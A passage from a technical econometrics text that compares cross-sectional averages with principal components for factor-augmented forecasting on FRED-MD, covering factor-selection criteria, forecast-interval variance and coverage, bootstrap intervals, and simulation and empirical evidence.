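Clustering raises the same problem as estimated signs, because the idiosyncratic errors influence which series are grouped together, whereas the theory for averages takes the groups as given. Stauskas and Westerlund formed their clusters once, from the data before the first forecast, so the outcomes to be forecast could not affect the grouping. But the clusters still depend on the errors in the estimation sample.

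### Checking for missed factors

The easiest check is to estimate the number of factors and compare it with the number of averages. If the estimate is right, this detects when there are too few averages, but not when loadings cancel or blocks are proportional.

Another check is how correlated the series remain after the averages are removed. For the eight block averages in FRED-MD, Stauskas and Westerlund found that the pairwise correlations between residuals averaged 0.008, and their absolute values averaged 0.077. Both numbers were lower than for the alternatives they tried, which they took as evidence that the averages had captured all the factors.

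The first number is weak evidence because a missed factor whose loadings average to zero creates positive correlations between some pairs and negative correlations between others, and these cancel in the mean. Absolute values avoid this problem, but they need a benchmark. With 721 months of independent data, sampling error alone would produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.03. A missed factor with loadings of mixed sign that explained about 8 per cent of each residual series would produce roughly the reported 0.077, but so would many small local correlations, which the theory allows. The comparison with the alternatives is also uneven, because eight averages will usually remove more correlation than two estimated factors.

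The rank condition depends on the rank of $\bar\Lambda$ and the number of factors r. For stationary data, Morico and Stauskas point to a rank classifier by De Vos, Everaert and Sarafidis (2024) as a way to test the condition. The loadings are unobserved, but the averages contain evidence about the rank. With the proportional blocks above, unit variances and 16 series per block, the covariance matrix of the two averages has eigenvalues of about 6.31 and 0.06. The second is the variance of the averaged noise, which suggests a rank of one. In the example with output and price blocks, the eigenvalues are 1.92 and 0.50, and the second is clearly larger than the noise variance.

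This kind of comparison can in principle detect all three failures, because it uses the individual series to count the factors and the averages to measure the rank. But the result can be no more reliable than the estimate of r, the number of factors. Published estimates of r for FRED-MD include two and seven, so the rank the averages need depends heavily on which estimate is used. The averages can also pass the check while missing a factor that is too weak for the counting method to detect.

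### Selecting among the averages

Information criteria can help to choose among the available averages. Ditzen and Stauskas examine two. The one that suits a panel divided into blocks comes from De Vos and Stauskas. For a candidate set S of g averages, regress every series on them and let $\hat E_i$ be the T × m matrix of residuals for the i-th series of each block. The forecaster then chooses the set with the smallest value of

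$$\mathrm{IC}(S) = \ln\det\Big(\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat E_i'\hat E_i\Big) + g\,m\,p, \qquad p = \frac{N+T}{NT}\ln\frac{NT}{N+T}$$

The criterion's first term favors a set of averages that explains the panel well, and the second penalizes the set's size. With eight averages, there are only 255 sets to compare. If the factors are stationary and the full set of averages satisfies the rank condition, the criterion selects a set that captures all the factors without redundant averages, with probability approaching one as N and T grow.

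The penalty is heavy when blocks are small. With 16 series per block and 807 months, p is about 0.18. In a panel of eight such blocks, the criterion adds another average only if that average removes about 16 per cent of the remaining variance in every block, or more in some blocks if it removes less in others. The first factor in FRED-MD explains about 16 per cent of the total variation, so the criterion could easily discard an average that the forecaster needs for a weaker factor.

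The criterion also cannot detect a factor that all the averages miss, because that factor stays in the residuals whichever set the forecaster tries and so has little effect on the ranking. The formula does not include the target, so it selects the averages that describe the panel best, which may not be the best predictors. Karabiyik and Westerlund instead chose averages by how well they explained the target, which serves forecasting more directly but does not check whether any factor is missing.

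Ditzen and Stauskas find that the information criteria select far too few averages even when the factors are only mildly non-stationary. Researchers had expected the criteria to work for factors that wander far from their mean, because averages can track such factors. Ditzen and Stauskas model a factor whose dependence on its own past approaches one as T grows, at a speed governed by a number τ between zero and one. If a set omits a needed average, the criterion's first term for that set can differ from its value for the correct set by an amount of order $T^\tau$, whereas with stationary factors the difference settles at a positive constant. This result does not give the sign of the difference, so the evidence that the criteria select too few averages comes mainly from the paper's simulations.

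Changing the penalty does not solve the problem, and neither does rescaling the first term to suit persistent factors. The idiosyncratic errors are stationary, so rescaling shrinks their part of the formula to zero. Ditzen and Stauskas advise researchers to transform the data before selecting averages. The standard FRED-MD transformations do this for most blocks, but housing starts and building permits enter as logarithms rather than growth rates and remain persistent. A forecaster who is unsure about the selection can keep all eight averages, since the redundant ones do little harm with a history this long.

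## How wide should a forecast interval be?

A 95 per cent forecast interval should contain its target in 95 per cent of samples. To see how wide it has to be, suppose first that there are as many averages as factors. Write $\Phi = \bar\Lambda^{-1}\alpha$ for the coefficients on the averages in a regression without estimation error. The forecast then misses the outcome by

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} - y_{T+h} = (\hat\theta-\theta)'w_T + (\hat\alpha-\Phi)'\bar x_T + \Phi'\bar e_T - u_{T+h}$$

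The first two terms come from estimating the coefficients, and their variance is of order 1/T. The third comes from using averages in place of factors, and its variance is of order 1/N. The last is the future shock, whose variance $\sigma_u^2$ does not shrink with more data.

### The variance of the forecast

Leaving out the shock gives the distance between the forecast and the conditional mean. Karabiyik and Westerlund show that this distance is approximately normal in large samples, with mean zero and variance

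$$V = \frac{\phi}{T} + \frac{\Phi'\Sigma_e\Phi}{N}, \qquad \phi = z_T'\Sigma_z^{-1}\Sigma_{zu}\Sigma_z^{-1}z_T$$

Here $z_t$ contains the factors and the known predictors, $\Sigma_z$ is the long-run average of $z_tz_t'$, and $\Sigma_{zu}$ is the long-run average of $u_{t+h}^2z_tz_t'$. As before, $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of $\sqrt N\,\bar e_t$. The coefficient error comes from past shocks, and the averaging error comes from the idiosyncratic errors at the latest date. The theory assumes that the idiosyncratic errors are independent of the shocks, so the two variances add.

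If the variance of the shocks is constant, φ simplifies to $\sigma_u^2 z_T'\Sigma_z^{-1}z_T$, which measures how unusual the latest predictors are. With a constant and one factor of mean zero and unit variance, it equals $\sigma_u^2(1+f_T^2)$. The coefficient term is ten times as large when the factor is three standard deviations from its mean as when it is at its mean, because the forecast multiplies any error in the slope by the factor's value.

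With one factor and uncorrelated errors, the averaging term is $\alpha^2\sigma_e^2/(\bar\lambda^2N)$, which does not depend on the current value of the factor. The table shows both terms for α = 1, an average loading of 0.5, unit variances and a factor one standard deviation above its mean.

| N and T | Coefficient term | Averaging term | 95 per cent interval, conditional mean | 95 per cent interval, outcome |
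|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 807 | 0.002 | 0.250 | ± 0.98 | ± 2.19 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.020 | 0.040 | ± 0.48 | ± 2.02 |
| 1,000 and 50 | 0.040 | 0.004 | ± 0.41 | ± 2.00 |

The forecast converges to the conditional mean at the rate $\min(\sqrt N,\sqrt T)$, because the sum of two errors shrinks only as fast as the slower one. If N is much smaller than T, as in FRED-MD, the averaging term dominates and the coefficient term can be ignored. If N is much larger than T, the coefficient term dominates and the forecaster can treat the averages as the factors.

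### What the condition on N and T does

The result requires $\sqrt T/N$ to go to zero, which keeps the attenuation small relative to the standard errors, but N and T can otherwise grow at any relative speed. This condition may be stricter than necessary for the forecast itself, because attenuation moves the forecast by an amount of order 1/N, which is small compared with the averaging error of order $1/\sqrt N$ when N is large. Fan and Liao prove the same rate of convergence for the forecast without this condition, but they do not derive an interval.

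Attenuation still matters in small blocks. With 16 series and the values in the table, the best coefficient on the average is 1.6 instead of 2. If the factor is two standard deviations above its mean, the forecast is too low by 0.4 on average, and the calculated standard error is also about 0.4. A nominal 95 per cent interval then contains the conditional mean only about 83 per cent of the time. Averaged over all values of the factor, coverage is about 92 per cent. The interval is therefore least reliable in deep recessions and strong booms, when people are probably most interested in it.

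### The conditional mean and the outcome

The right interval depends on whether the forecast is of the conditional mean or of the outcome itself. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, derived both kinds for forecasts that use principal components. They point out that if the target is inflation, the conditional mean can be read as expected inflation. An economist who wants to know what a well-informed person should expect needs the interval for the conditional mean, while someone planning for the inflation that actually occurs needs the interval for the outcome, with variance $\sigma_u^2+V$.

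As N and T grow, the interval for the conditional mean shrinks to a point, while the interval for the outcome narrows only to ±1.96$\sigma_u$. In the example with 16 series, an interval based only on the variance of the shock would cover the outcome about 92 per cent of the time instead of 95.

The outcome interval also needs an assumption about the distribution of the shock. The central limit theorem makes the coefficient and averaging errors approximately normal because each combines many small errors. The theorem doesn't apply to the future shock, which is a single draw. Karabiyik and Westerlund, like Bai and Ng, assume that the shock is normal with constant variance.

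How much this assumption matters depends on what goes wrong:

- **Heavy tails.** If the shocks follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, ±1.96 standard deviations still cover 95 per cent of them. But a nominal 99 per cent interval covers just under 98 per cent, so it is missed more than twice as often as it should be.
- **Skewness.** If the shocks have an exponential distribution shifted to mean zero, the interval covers about 95 per cent, but every miss is on the same side.
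- **Changing variance.** If the current shock has twice the average standard deviation, as in a crisis, coverage falls to about 67 per cent.

### Computing the intervals

The formula for V contains unobserved factors and loadings, but the forecaster does not need to estimate them separately. When m equals r, $\hat\alpha$ estimates $\Phi$ directly.

1. **Run the forecasting regression.** Keep the coefficients $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\alpha$ and the residuals $\hat u_{t+h}$. The average squared residual is $\hat\sigma_u^2$.

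2. **Estimate the coefficient term.** Let $\hat z_t$ contain the averages and the known predictors. Compute
$$\hat\phi = \hat z_T'\hat\Sigma_z^{-1}\hat\Sigma_{zu}\hat\Sigma_z^{-1}\hat z_T, \qquad \hat\Sigma_z = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-h}\hat z_t\hat z_t', \qquad \hat\Sigma_{zu} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-h}\hat u_{t+h}^2\hat z_t\hat z_t'$$

3. **Estimate the idiosyncratic errors.** Regress every series in the panel on the averages and keep the residuals $\hat e_{i,t}$.

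4. **Estimate their covariance matrix.** If the errors are uncorrelated across series, use
$$\hat\Sigma_e = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{t=1}^T\hat e_{i,t}\hat e_{i,t}'$$
If they are weakly correlated, choose a number n that is small relative to both N and T, let $\hat s_t$ be the sum of $\hat e_{i,t}$ over the first n series of each block, and use
$$\hat\Sigma_e = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^T\hat s_t\hat s_t'$$

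5. **Form the intervals.** With $\hat V = \hat\phi/T + \hat\alpha'\hat\Sigma_e\hat\alpha/N$, the 95 per cent intervals are
$$\text{conditional mean: } \hat y_{T+h|T}\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat V}, \qquad \text{outcome: } \hat y_{T+h|T}\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma_u^2+\hat V}$$

The errors may also be noisier in some periods than in others. For errors that are uncorrelated across series, Karabiyik and Westerlund suggest using only the residuals from the latest date, averaged over the N series. This is appropriate because the forecast contains only that date's averaging error, but the estimate is noisy when the blocks are small.

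The formula for correlated errors uses only n series because with all N the sum $\hat s_t$ would be zero. Each series is regressed on the averages, so the residuals in a block add up to exactly zero at every date. With n = N, the formula would therefore estimate the averaging error as zero even when it isn't. A smaller n reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the errors are independent and all loadings are equal, the estimate is too low by a fraction n/N.

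Bai and Ng use the rule $n = \min(\sqrt N,\sqrt T)$ in their simulations, and Karabiyik and Westerlund adopt it, rounding down. For a block of 16 series in FRED-MD, the rule gives four series, and the resulting estimate is a quarter too low in the simple case.

The choice of the n series also matters. Both simulation studies arrange the series so that neighbours are the most strongly correlated, and both use the first n. With 30 series and correlations that halve with each step of distance, the first five series capture about 78 per cent of the variance that the formula should measure. In a random order, the first five would capture only about 44 per cent on average, because they would leave out most of the correlated pairs. Bai and Ng acknowledge that cross-sectional data have no natural ordering, but their proof assumes that the first n series become representative as n grows. That may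 not hold in a real database, so it would be sensible to try several orderings.

When the horizon is longer than one period, forecast errors overlap, and the formula for $\hat\Sigma_{zu}$ ignores this. If the target is average growth over the next twelve months and the monthly shocks are independent, forecast errors from neighbouring months share eleven of their twelve shocks. For a regression with only a constant, the correct variance is then about twelve times the formula's value. With 807 months and small blocks, the averaging term is still larger, but with 100 months the mistake could be serious. The usual remedy is to add covariances between nearby dates to $\hat\Sigma_{zu}$, as in the Newey–West method.

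### Redundant averages make the interval too wide

When there are more cross-sectional averages than factors, the forecast is still approximately normal around the conditional mean, but the usual estimate of the averaging term no longer converges to the right value.

Return to the example of one factor and two averages, with loadings, variances and factor effect all equal to one. The ideal coefficients are 1/2 and 1/2, so the correct value of $\Phi'\Sigma_e\Phi$ is 1/2. The estimated coefficients are approximately $1/2-\delta$ and $1/2+\delta$, where δ has a variance of about N/(2T). The estimate is therefore

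$$\hat\alpha'\hat\Sigma_e\hat\alpha \approx \Big(\frac12-\delta\Big)^2+\Big(\frac12+\delta\Big)^2 = \frac12+2\delta^2$$

If N and T grow in proportion, δ does not vanish, and the estimate converges to a random variable instead of a constant. On average, the estimate is too large by N/T, which becomes an excess of 1/T in $\hat V$ after division by N.

This counts the same uncertainty twice, since $\hat\phi/T$ already allows for the error in the redundant coefficient. In general, the average excess is about $(m-r)\sigma_u^2/T$, the same amount that estimating the redundant coefficients adds to the mean squared forecast error.

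Karabiyik and Westerlund prove that the intervals cover at least the stated share if T/N goes to zero. In that case the true averaging error is negligible relative to the coefficient error, so V is approximately φ/T. The estimate of V also includes a variance formula evaluated at the wrong coefficients. This term can only widen the interval, because a variance formula can't be negative whatever the coefficients are.

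In the example, the condition on T/N is not needed, since $1/2+2\delta^2$ is never below the correct value. When T grows faster than N, δ goes to zero and the estimate becomes correct. This conflicts with another theorem in the working paper, which implies that an error remains even then. The theorem's formula would give a limit of 1.25 in this example, but calculating the coefficients directly gives 0.5. That part of the paper therefore looks wrong, and the intervals are probably conservative under broader conditions than those stated there.

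### Coverage in simulations

In their 2019 working paper, Karabiyik and Westerlund checked the intervals in the same simulations they used to study redundant averages. The forecast horizon is four periods, the single factor has a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5, and the shocks are independent and normal. Eight designs combine three choices: one average or two, uncorrelated or correlated idiosyncratic errors, and equal or unequal error variances. Each design covers 16 combinations of N and T, from 30 to 200, with 5,000 samples per combination. The principal components calculations use the true number of factors.

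The table gives the percentage of nominal 95 per cent intervals that contain the conditional mean when the error variances are equal. Each cell lists the percentage for averages first and for principal components second.

| N and T | One average, uncorrelated errors | One average, correlated errors | Two averages, uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 95, 90 | 92, 94 | 98, 90 |
| 30 and 200 | 93, 65 | 89, 84 | 95, 66 |
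| 100 and 100 | 95, 88 | 93, 94 | 97, 88 |
| 200 and 30 | 95, 94 | 95, 95 | 98, 94 |
| 200 and 200 | 94, 88 | 93, 94 | 97, 88 |

The intervals based on averages are fairly reliable. Their lowest coverage in all eight designs is 87 per cent, with 30 series, 200 dates and errors that are correlated and have unequal variances. The lowest coverage for principal components is 55 per cent. Intervals that use the true factors have coverage between 94 and 96 per cent, so estimating the coefficients has little effect on coverage by itself.

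Coverage of 98 per cent with a redundant average occurs mostly when T is small, as the excess of 1/T implies. Karabiyik and Westerlund describe the effect of the conservative intervals as almost nonexistent. Two or three percentage points of extra coverage are a small drawback for a method that doesn't require knowing the number of factors. The excess would be larger in a panel with many redundant averages and a short history, but the simulations include only one redundant average.

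The advantage of averages over principal components is less general than it appears from the first column. With one average and correlated errors of equal variance, principal components come closer to 95 per cent in five of the 16 combinations of N and T, averages come closer in three, and the two methods are tied to two decimals in the other eight. Most macroeconomic panels probably have correlated errors.

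The 65 per cent figure must come from the estimated variance rather than the forecasts, because the forecasts from principal components in that design are about as accurate as those from averages. Their intervals must therefore be only about half as wide as they should be. With uncorrelated errors, 50 series and 200 dates, coverage was 88 to 94 per cent in Bai and Ng's simulations, depending on the variance estimator, compared with 75 per cent in Karabiyik and Westerlund's. With correlated errors, Bai and Ng found 78 per cent even with the estimator designed for correlation, while Karabiyik and Westerlund found 90. The designs differ, since Bai and Ng used two more persistent factors, but the gap is large enough that I would not treat either set of numbers as typical of principal components.

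Outcome intervals contain the outcome 95 to 97 per cent of the time in every design for both methods. This is a weak test, because the shock accounts for most of the variance and the simulated shocks are normal, as the formula assumes.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap replaces the normal approximation with artificial samples built from the data. Gonçalves and Perron (2011), in *Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models*, developed a two-step bootstrap for principal components. The researcher first creates an artificial panel by adding resampled residuals to the estimated common part of each series, and estimates the factors again from it. The second step is to create an artificial target in the same way and regress it on the new factor estimates. Repeating both steps many times shows how much the coefficients vary when the factors are estimated too.

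The two-step bootstrap is useful when N is small relative to $\sqrt T$. If $\sqrt T/N$ approaches a positive constant, the estimated coefficients have a bias that the usual normal distribution leaves out but the bootstrap reproduces. The simplest version multiplies each residual by an independent random number, which destroys any correlation between series. When the bias is present, this version is therefore valid only if the idiosyncratic errors are independent across series. *Bootstrapping factor models with cross sectional dependence* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2018) extends the approach to correlated errors.

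*Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Factor Models* (Gonçalves, Perron and Djogbenou, 2017) is the most relevant work on forecast intervals. It constructs intervals for both the conditional mean and the outcome, without requiring normal shocks. Even when the shocks are normal, the bootstrap gives more accurate intervals if N is fairly small, because it reduces the bias in the coefficients. For horizons longer than one period, *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation* (Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron, 2015) proposes two versions of the bootstrap that preserve correlation between neighbouring forecast errors, and finds better coverage for the coefficients. *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) studies the case of weak factors.

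All these methods use principal components. The bootstrap of De Vos and Stauskas uses averages, but it is designed for panel slopes and does not produce forecast intervals. Adapting the two-step method to averages looks straightforward when m equals r. If some averages are redundant, an artificial panel built from all m of them would contain m factors instead of r. The bootstrap would then treat the noise in the redundant averages as signal, and its intervals would probably be too wide for the same reason as the analytical ones.

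## Do averages forecast better than principal components?

If all series are equally noisy and their errors are independent, principal components should estimate the factors at least as precisely as averages do. Take one factor, one block and a history long enough to make the principal components weights accurate. Dividing the average by the mean loading gives the factor plus an error of $\bar e_t/\bar\lambda$. Principal components instead weight each series by its loading:

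$$\hat f_t^{PC} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i x_{i,t}}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = f_t + \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i e_{i,t}}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

A series that responds strongly to the factor counts for more, and a series with a loading of zero, which contains only noise, drops out. If every error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the two estimates have error variances of

$$\text{average: } \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N\bar\lambda^2}, \qquad \text{principal components: } \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N\cdot\frac1N\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

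The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the loadings and a list of ones, gives $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2 \le N\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Dividing by N² shows that the squared mean loading cannot exceed the mean squared loading. The variance for principal components is therefore never larger than the variance for averages, and the two are equal only if all the loadings are the same. Karabiyik and Westerlund make this comparison for one factor and one average.

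The ratio of the principal components variance to the variance of the average is the squared mean loading divided by the mean squared loading. For loadings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared mean is 0.25 and the mean square is 0.333, so the ratio is three quarters, and an average needs 40 series to match principal components with 30. For loadings spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.92. The ratio falls to zero when the loadings average to zero.

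Even a ratio of 0.75 makes only a modest difference to forecast accuracy. With 30 series, loadings between 0 and 1, a factor effect of one and variances of one, the shock adds 1 to the mean squared error under either method, while the noise adds 0.12 with the average and 0.09 with principal components.

### Why the ranking is open in general

The argument fails when some series are much noisier than others. Westerlund and Urbain (2011) state in *Cross sectional averages or principal components?* that even then, principal components estimate the factors at least as precisely as averages do, but this is too strong. Suppose half the series have a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1, and the other half have a loading of 2 and an error variance of 100. Principal components give the noisier half twice as much weight. The resulting factor estimate has an error variance of about 32/N, compared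 with 22/N for the plain average.

Standardizing the series first, as forecasters usually do, reverses this result. If the factor has unit variance, dividing each series by its standard deviation shrinks the loadings of the noisy half from 2 to 0.2. The variance of the error in the estimated factor is then about 2.0/N for principal components and 3.6/N for the average. Both methods improve greatly, and the principal components weights come close to the best possible ones, which are proportional to each series' loading divided by its noise variance.

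Correlated errors can do more damage. Suppose a panel has ten output series with independent errors and 40 overlapping price indexes whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Every series has unit variance and a loading of 0.6 on the one factor that matters. The price indexes are so numerous that the first principal component picks up their shared error and leaves about 41 per cent of the factor's variance unexplained. A regression on the two block averages leaves only 13 per cent unexplained, because it can give the price average a low weight. The shared error is strictly a second factor, so a forecaster who kept two components would do as well as with the two averages. In this example, the number of components matters more than the choice between components and averages.

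The principal components method also has to estimate its weights. With unit variances and 30 dates, each estimated loading has a standard error of about 0.18, which is large if the loadings lie between 0 and 1. Cross-sectional averages avoid this error because their weights are equal. Karabiyik and Westerlund conclude that "nothing can be said" in general about which method is more efficient, and turn to simulations.

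Plain principal components can also be improved. *Feasible Weighted Projected Principal Component Analysis for Factor Models* (2021) develops a version that accounts for correlated errors and observed characteristics of the series. In its simulated forecasts one and twelve periods ahead, this version generally had lower forecast errors than the plain one.

### Simulated forecasts

Karabiyik and Westerlund compared the methods in the same eight designs they used to check forecast intervals. The table gives the mean squared gap between the forecast and the conditional mean for 30 series per block and 200 dates. A forecaster who knew the factors would have an error of 0.01.

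| Design | Averages | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| One average, uncorrelated errors, equal variances | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| One average, correlated errors, equal variances | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One average, uncorrelated errors, unequal variances | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| One average, correlated errors, unequal variances | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Two averages, uncorrelated errors, equal variances | 0.05 | 0.07 |
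| Two averages, correlated errors, equal variances | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Two averages, uncorrelated errors, unequal variances | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Two averages, correlated errors, unequal variances | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Principal components forecast better than a single average in every design, and their lead is largest when the errors are correlated and have unequal variances. Correlation between neighbouring series helps them in that design because their weights vary from one series to the next, so they pass on less of the noise that neighbours share. In a large panel, this correlation should lower the ratio of the two variances from 0.75 to about 0.63.

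Which method forecasts better depends heavily on the number of dates. With one average and 200 dates, principal components have the lower error in 12 of the 16 combinations of design and panel size, and the methods tie in the other four. With 30 dates, averages have the lower error in 13 of the 16. With 200 series, 30 dates and the simplest error structure, averages have an error of 0.08 and principal components 0.11, while the true factors give 0.07. This pattern would be expected if the main weakness of principal components is the error from estimating the weights.

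The results with two averages are harder to accept. In theory, principal components should still do better when the errors are independent and have equal variances. If principal components use both blocks, their error variance should be about 2.4/N, compared with 3.2/N for the best combination of the two averages. They should also be more accurate with two blocks than with one, but their errors in the two cases are the same to two decimals in 15 of the 16 combinations of N and T. The most likely explanation is that Karabiyik and Westerlund extracted the component from only one of the blocks. The averages would then have used twice as many series, and their lead would reflect the extra data.

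Karabiyik and Westerlund also report errors for the outcome itself. With one average, principal components have lower errors on this measure, even in short samples. But these numbers look too low to be forecast errors. With 30 dates, the true factors give mean squared errors between 0.89 and 0.96, although the shock alone has a variance of 1. The errors for the conditional mean do not have this problem.

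### The success of equal weights elsewhere

Karabiyik and Westerlund motivate averages partly by analogy with combining forecasts. A simple average of several forecasts of the same outcome often beats a combination with estimated weights, even though the best weights are rarely equal. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed it to error in estimating the weights, which can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it.

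Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, made 119 forecasts of each of five US series, each using one FRED-MD predictor. They then estimated the 119 combining weights by least squares from 480 months of data. The combined forecasts had one-month-ahead mean squared errors 18 to 106 per cent higher than those of the simple average.

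The analogy with factor estimation is loose. Equal weights are a natural starting point for combining forecasts because all the forecasts predict the same outcome, whereas the series in a panel respond to the factors with different strengths and sometimes with opposite signs. Principal components analysis also estimates its weights from the movements of the whole panel, without using the target, so it is less prone to overfitting than a regression of one target on 119 forecasts. A forecast with block averages still requires an estimated coefficient for each average.

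Equal weights are not always the best choice for combining forecasts either. Lee and Lee improved on the simple average by adding selected individual forecasts' deviations from that average. One version of their method lowered the mean squared error of one-month-ahead forecasts by 2 to 13 per cent for all five series, but most of the gain disappeared at three months. Adding further factors estimated by principal components did not help. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017) compared five classes of forecasting models and found that the simple average of forecasts was best for stock returns, whereas a small model using only past inflation predicted changes in inflation better than models with many predictors.

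### An application to 132 US series

The most direct evidence on actual forecasts comes from Karabiyik and Westerlund's application to 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2003. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The first forecast used data up to April 1968, and each later one added the data that had since become available.

Both forecasting regressions included a constant, the current value of the target and the estimated factors. Karabiyik and Westerlund used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose among all combinations of the 14 categories for the averages, and to choose the number of principal components. The table gives mean squared errors as percentages of those from a regression with only a constant and the current value. Each cell lists averages first and principal components second.

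| Target | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 71, 80 | 55, 62 | 42, 49 |
| Real personal income less transfers | 70, 77 | 60, 62 | 60, 67 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 75, 85 | 58, 64 | 40, 44 |
| Payroll employment | 76, 84 | 52, 58 | 37, 39 |
| Consumer prices | 67, 69 | 66, 75 | 66, 88 |
| Consumption deflator | 66, 66 | 69, 72 | 71, 86 |
| Consumer prices less food and energy | 72, 69 | 73, 83 | 77, 99 |
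| Producer prices, finished goods | 67, 66 | 62, 69 | 65, 70 |

Averages had a lower error than principal components in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions were all forecasts of price indexes at 6 months, and two of these differences were tiny. The average reduction in mean squared error was 5 per cent at 6 months, 9 per cent at 12 and 14 per cent at 24.

The results differed between real activity and prices. At a six-month horizon, averages were about 10 per cent better than principal components for real activity and 1 per cent worse for prices. At 24 months, they were about 9 per cent better for real activity and 18 per cent better for prices. Karabiyik and Westerlund suggest that averages suffer less from the uncertainty of longer horizons, but this does not explain why the advantage for real activity hardly changed with the horizon.

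The 21 wins out of 24 are less impressive than they sound, because the targets within each group move together and all the forecasts come from one dataset. At a horizon of 24 months, forecasts made in neighbouring months cover almost the same outcome period, and the whole exercise contains only about 17 non-overlapping two-year periods. Karabiyik and Westerlund do not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

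The comparison also allowed a more flexible choice of averages than of components. With 14 averages there are 16,383 possible combinations, so the criterion could pick whichever categories best explained each target. The components were added in a fixed order, according to how much of the panel's variance they explain, so a forecaster who needed the fifth also had to include the first four. Some categories, such as consumption, contain a single series, so the search could also select individual predictors. The advantage of averages may therefore come from choosing predictors for each target rather than from equal weights. The size of the gains also suggests this. In the simulations, the choice of method changes the mean squared error by at most 0.05 when the shock has a variance of 1, whereas the reduction for consumer prices at 24 months is 26 per cent.

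A wide search can also hurt forecasts, because it may select averages that fit past noise. Karabiyik and Westerlund do not make clear whether they repeated the search at each forecast date or searched the full sample once. If they repeated it, the averages outperformed principal components despite this risk. If they searched only once, the selection used outcomes that a forecaster at the time could not have known.

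A fairer comparison would search over all combinations of an equal number of components, or use all the averages and a fixed number of components. It would also use the data as first published, because the 1960–2003 dataset contains later revisions that may not affect the two methods equally.

### Evidence from panel regressions

Researchers have compared the two methods more thoroughly in panel regressions, where the goal is to estimate a slope rather than to forecast. Kapetanios and Pesaran (2005), in *Alternative Approaches to Estimation and Inference in Large Multifactor Panels*, simulated panels with 30 to 200 units and dates, up to four unobserved factors and up to three regressors. Slopes estimated with principal components were much more biased than those estimated with averages, and tests based on the principal-component estimates rejected the true slope far too often.

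Part of the problem was deciding which factors to include. In a further experiment, Kapetanios and Pesaran assumed that the researcher observed the true factors but had to select those that belonged in the outcome equation. The estimates were still poor when the history was short. When the history was long, the selection became reliable and the estimates outperformed those based on averages. Forecasters face the same selection problem, and they do not avoid it by using averages if they have to choose among 14 of them.

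The design also favoured averages. The loadings in the outcome equation had a mean of 1 and a variance of only 0.04, so the squared mean loading was 96 per cent of the mean squared loading. Principal components could therefore gain almost no precision from unequal weights.

Westerlund and Urbain explain how the less precise factor estimate can produce the better slope estimate. When N and T grow in proportion, the bias in the slope has two parts. One depends on the variance of the estimated factors and favours principal components. The other arises because each unit's own errors enter the factor estimates, and it can offset the first. In their simulations, the two parts nearly cancelled for averages but not for principal components. With 200 units, 200 dates, equal error variances and unequal loadings, a test at the 5 per cent level rejected the true slope in 5 per cent of samples with averages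 and 40 per cent with principal components. The published version of the paper is *Cross-sectional averages versus principal components* (2015).

This offsetting bias does not enter the forecasting theory, where the precision of the latest factor estimates matters directly. The slope results are therefore weak evidence that averages forecast better. Westerlund and Urbain's comparison of factor precision is the part of their analysis most relevant to forecasting, and it shows that principal components estimate the factors more precisely when the errors have equal variances.

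### Newer forecasting studies

Later work on averages with FRED-MD has mostly tested whether they improve on a model without factors, and principal components remain the usual factor benchmark. For example, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, tested a small neural network on 123 FRED-MD series, using only the data available at each forecast date from August 1999 to December 2024. Their factor model used principal components, with the number of factors chosen by an information criterion. The six models they compared did not include one based on block averages.

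That factor model barely improved on a first-order autoregression, which predicts each series from its own latest value. The median ratio of the model's root mean squared error to the autoregression's was 0.98 one month ahead and 1.01 twelve months ahead. For industrial production at twelve months the ratio was 1.02, whereas the principal components forecasts in Karabiyik and Westerlund's application correspond to a ratio of about 0.79. This contrast suggests that the large gains from factors in the older data may not carry over to recent decades with either method. It does not show which method is better, because the two studies cover different periods and treat data revisions differently. The neural network did better than the factor model at all horizons from one month to twelve, with median ratios of 0.97 at one month and 0.995 at twelve.

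*Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) also builds its forecasting indexes from principal components. The second component of the panel's cyclical movements predicted inflation better than the four other indexes one month ahead in 1970–1996 and six to twelve months ahead in 2015–2024. The component that explains most of the panel's variance was therefore not always the best predictor, which is a reason to select predictors for each target when forecasting with principal components, as with averages.

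## How can one test whether the averages improve a forecast?

Averages may lower forecast errors in one dataset by luck, so a forecaster needs to know how large a reduction chance alone could produce. The standard approach replays history. The forecaster estimates two regressions on the first $T_0$ dates and uses each to forecast the next outcome. That outcome then joins the data, and the procedure repeats until the end of the sample, which gives $P = T - T_0$ forecasts from each regression. The smaller regression contains only the known predictors, and the larger one adds the m averages:

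$$\hat u_{1,t+1} = y_{t+1} - \hat\theta_{1,t}'w_t, \qquad \hat u_{2,t+1} = y_{t+1} - \hat\theta_{2,t}'w_t - \hat\alpha_t'\bar x_t$$

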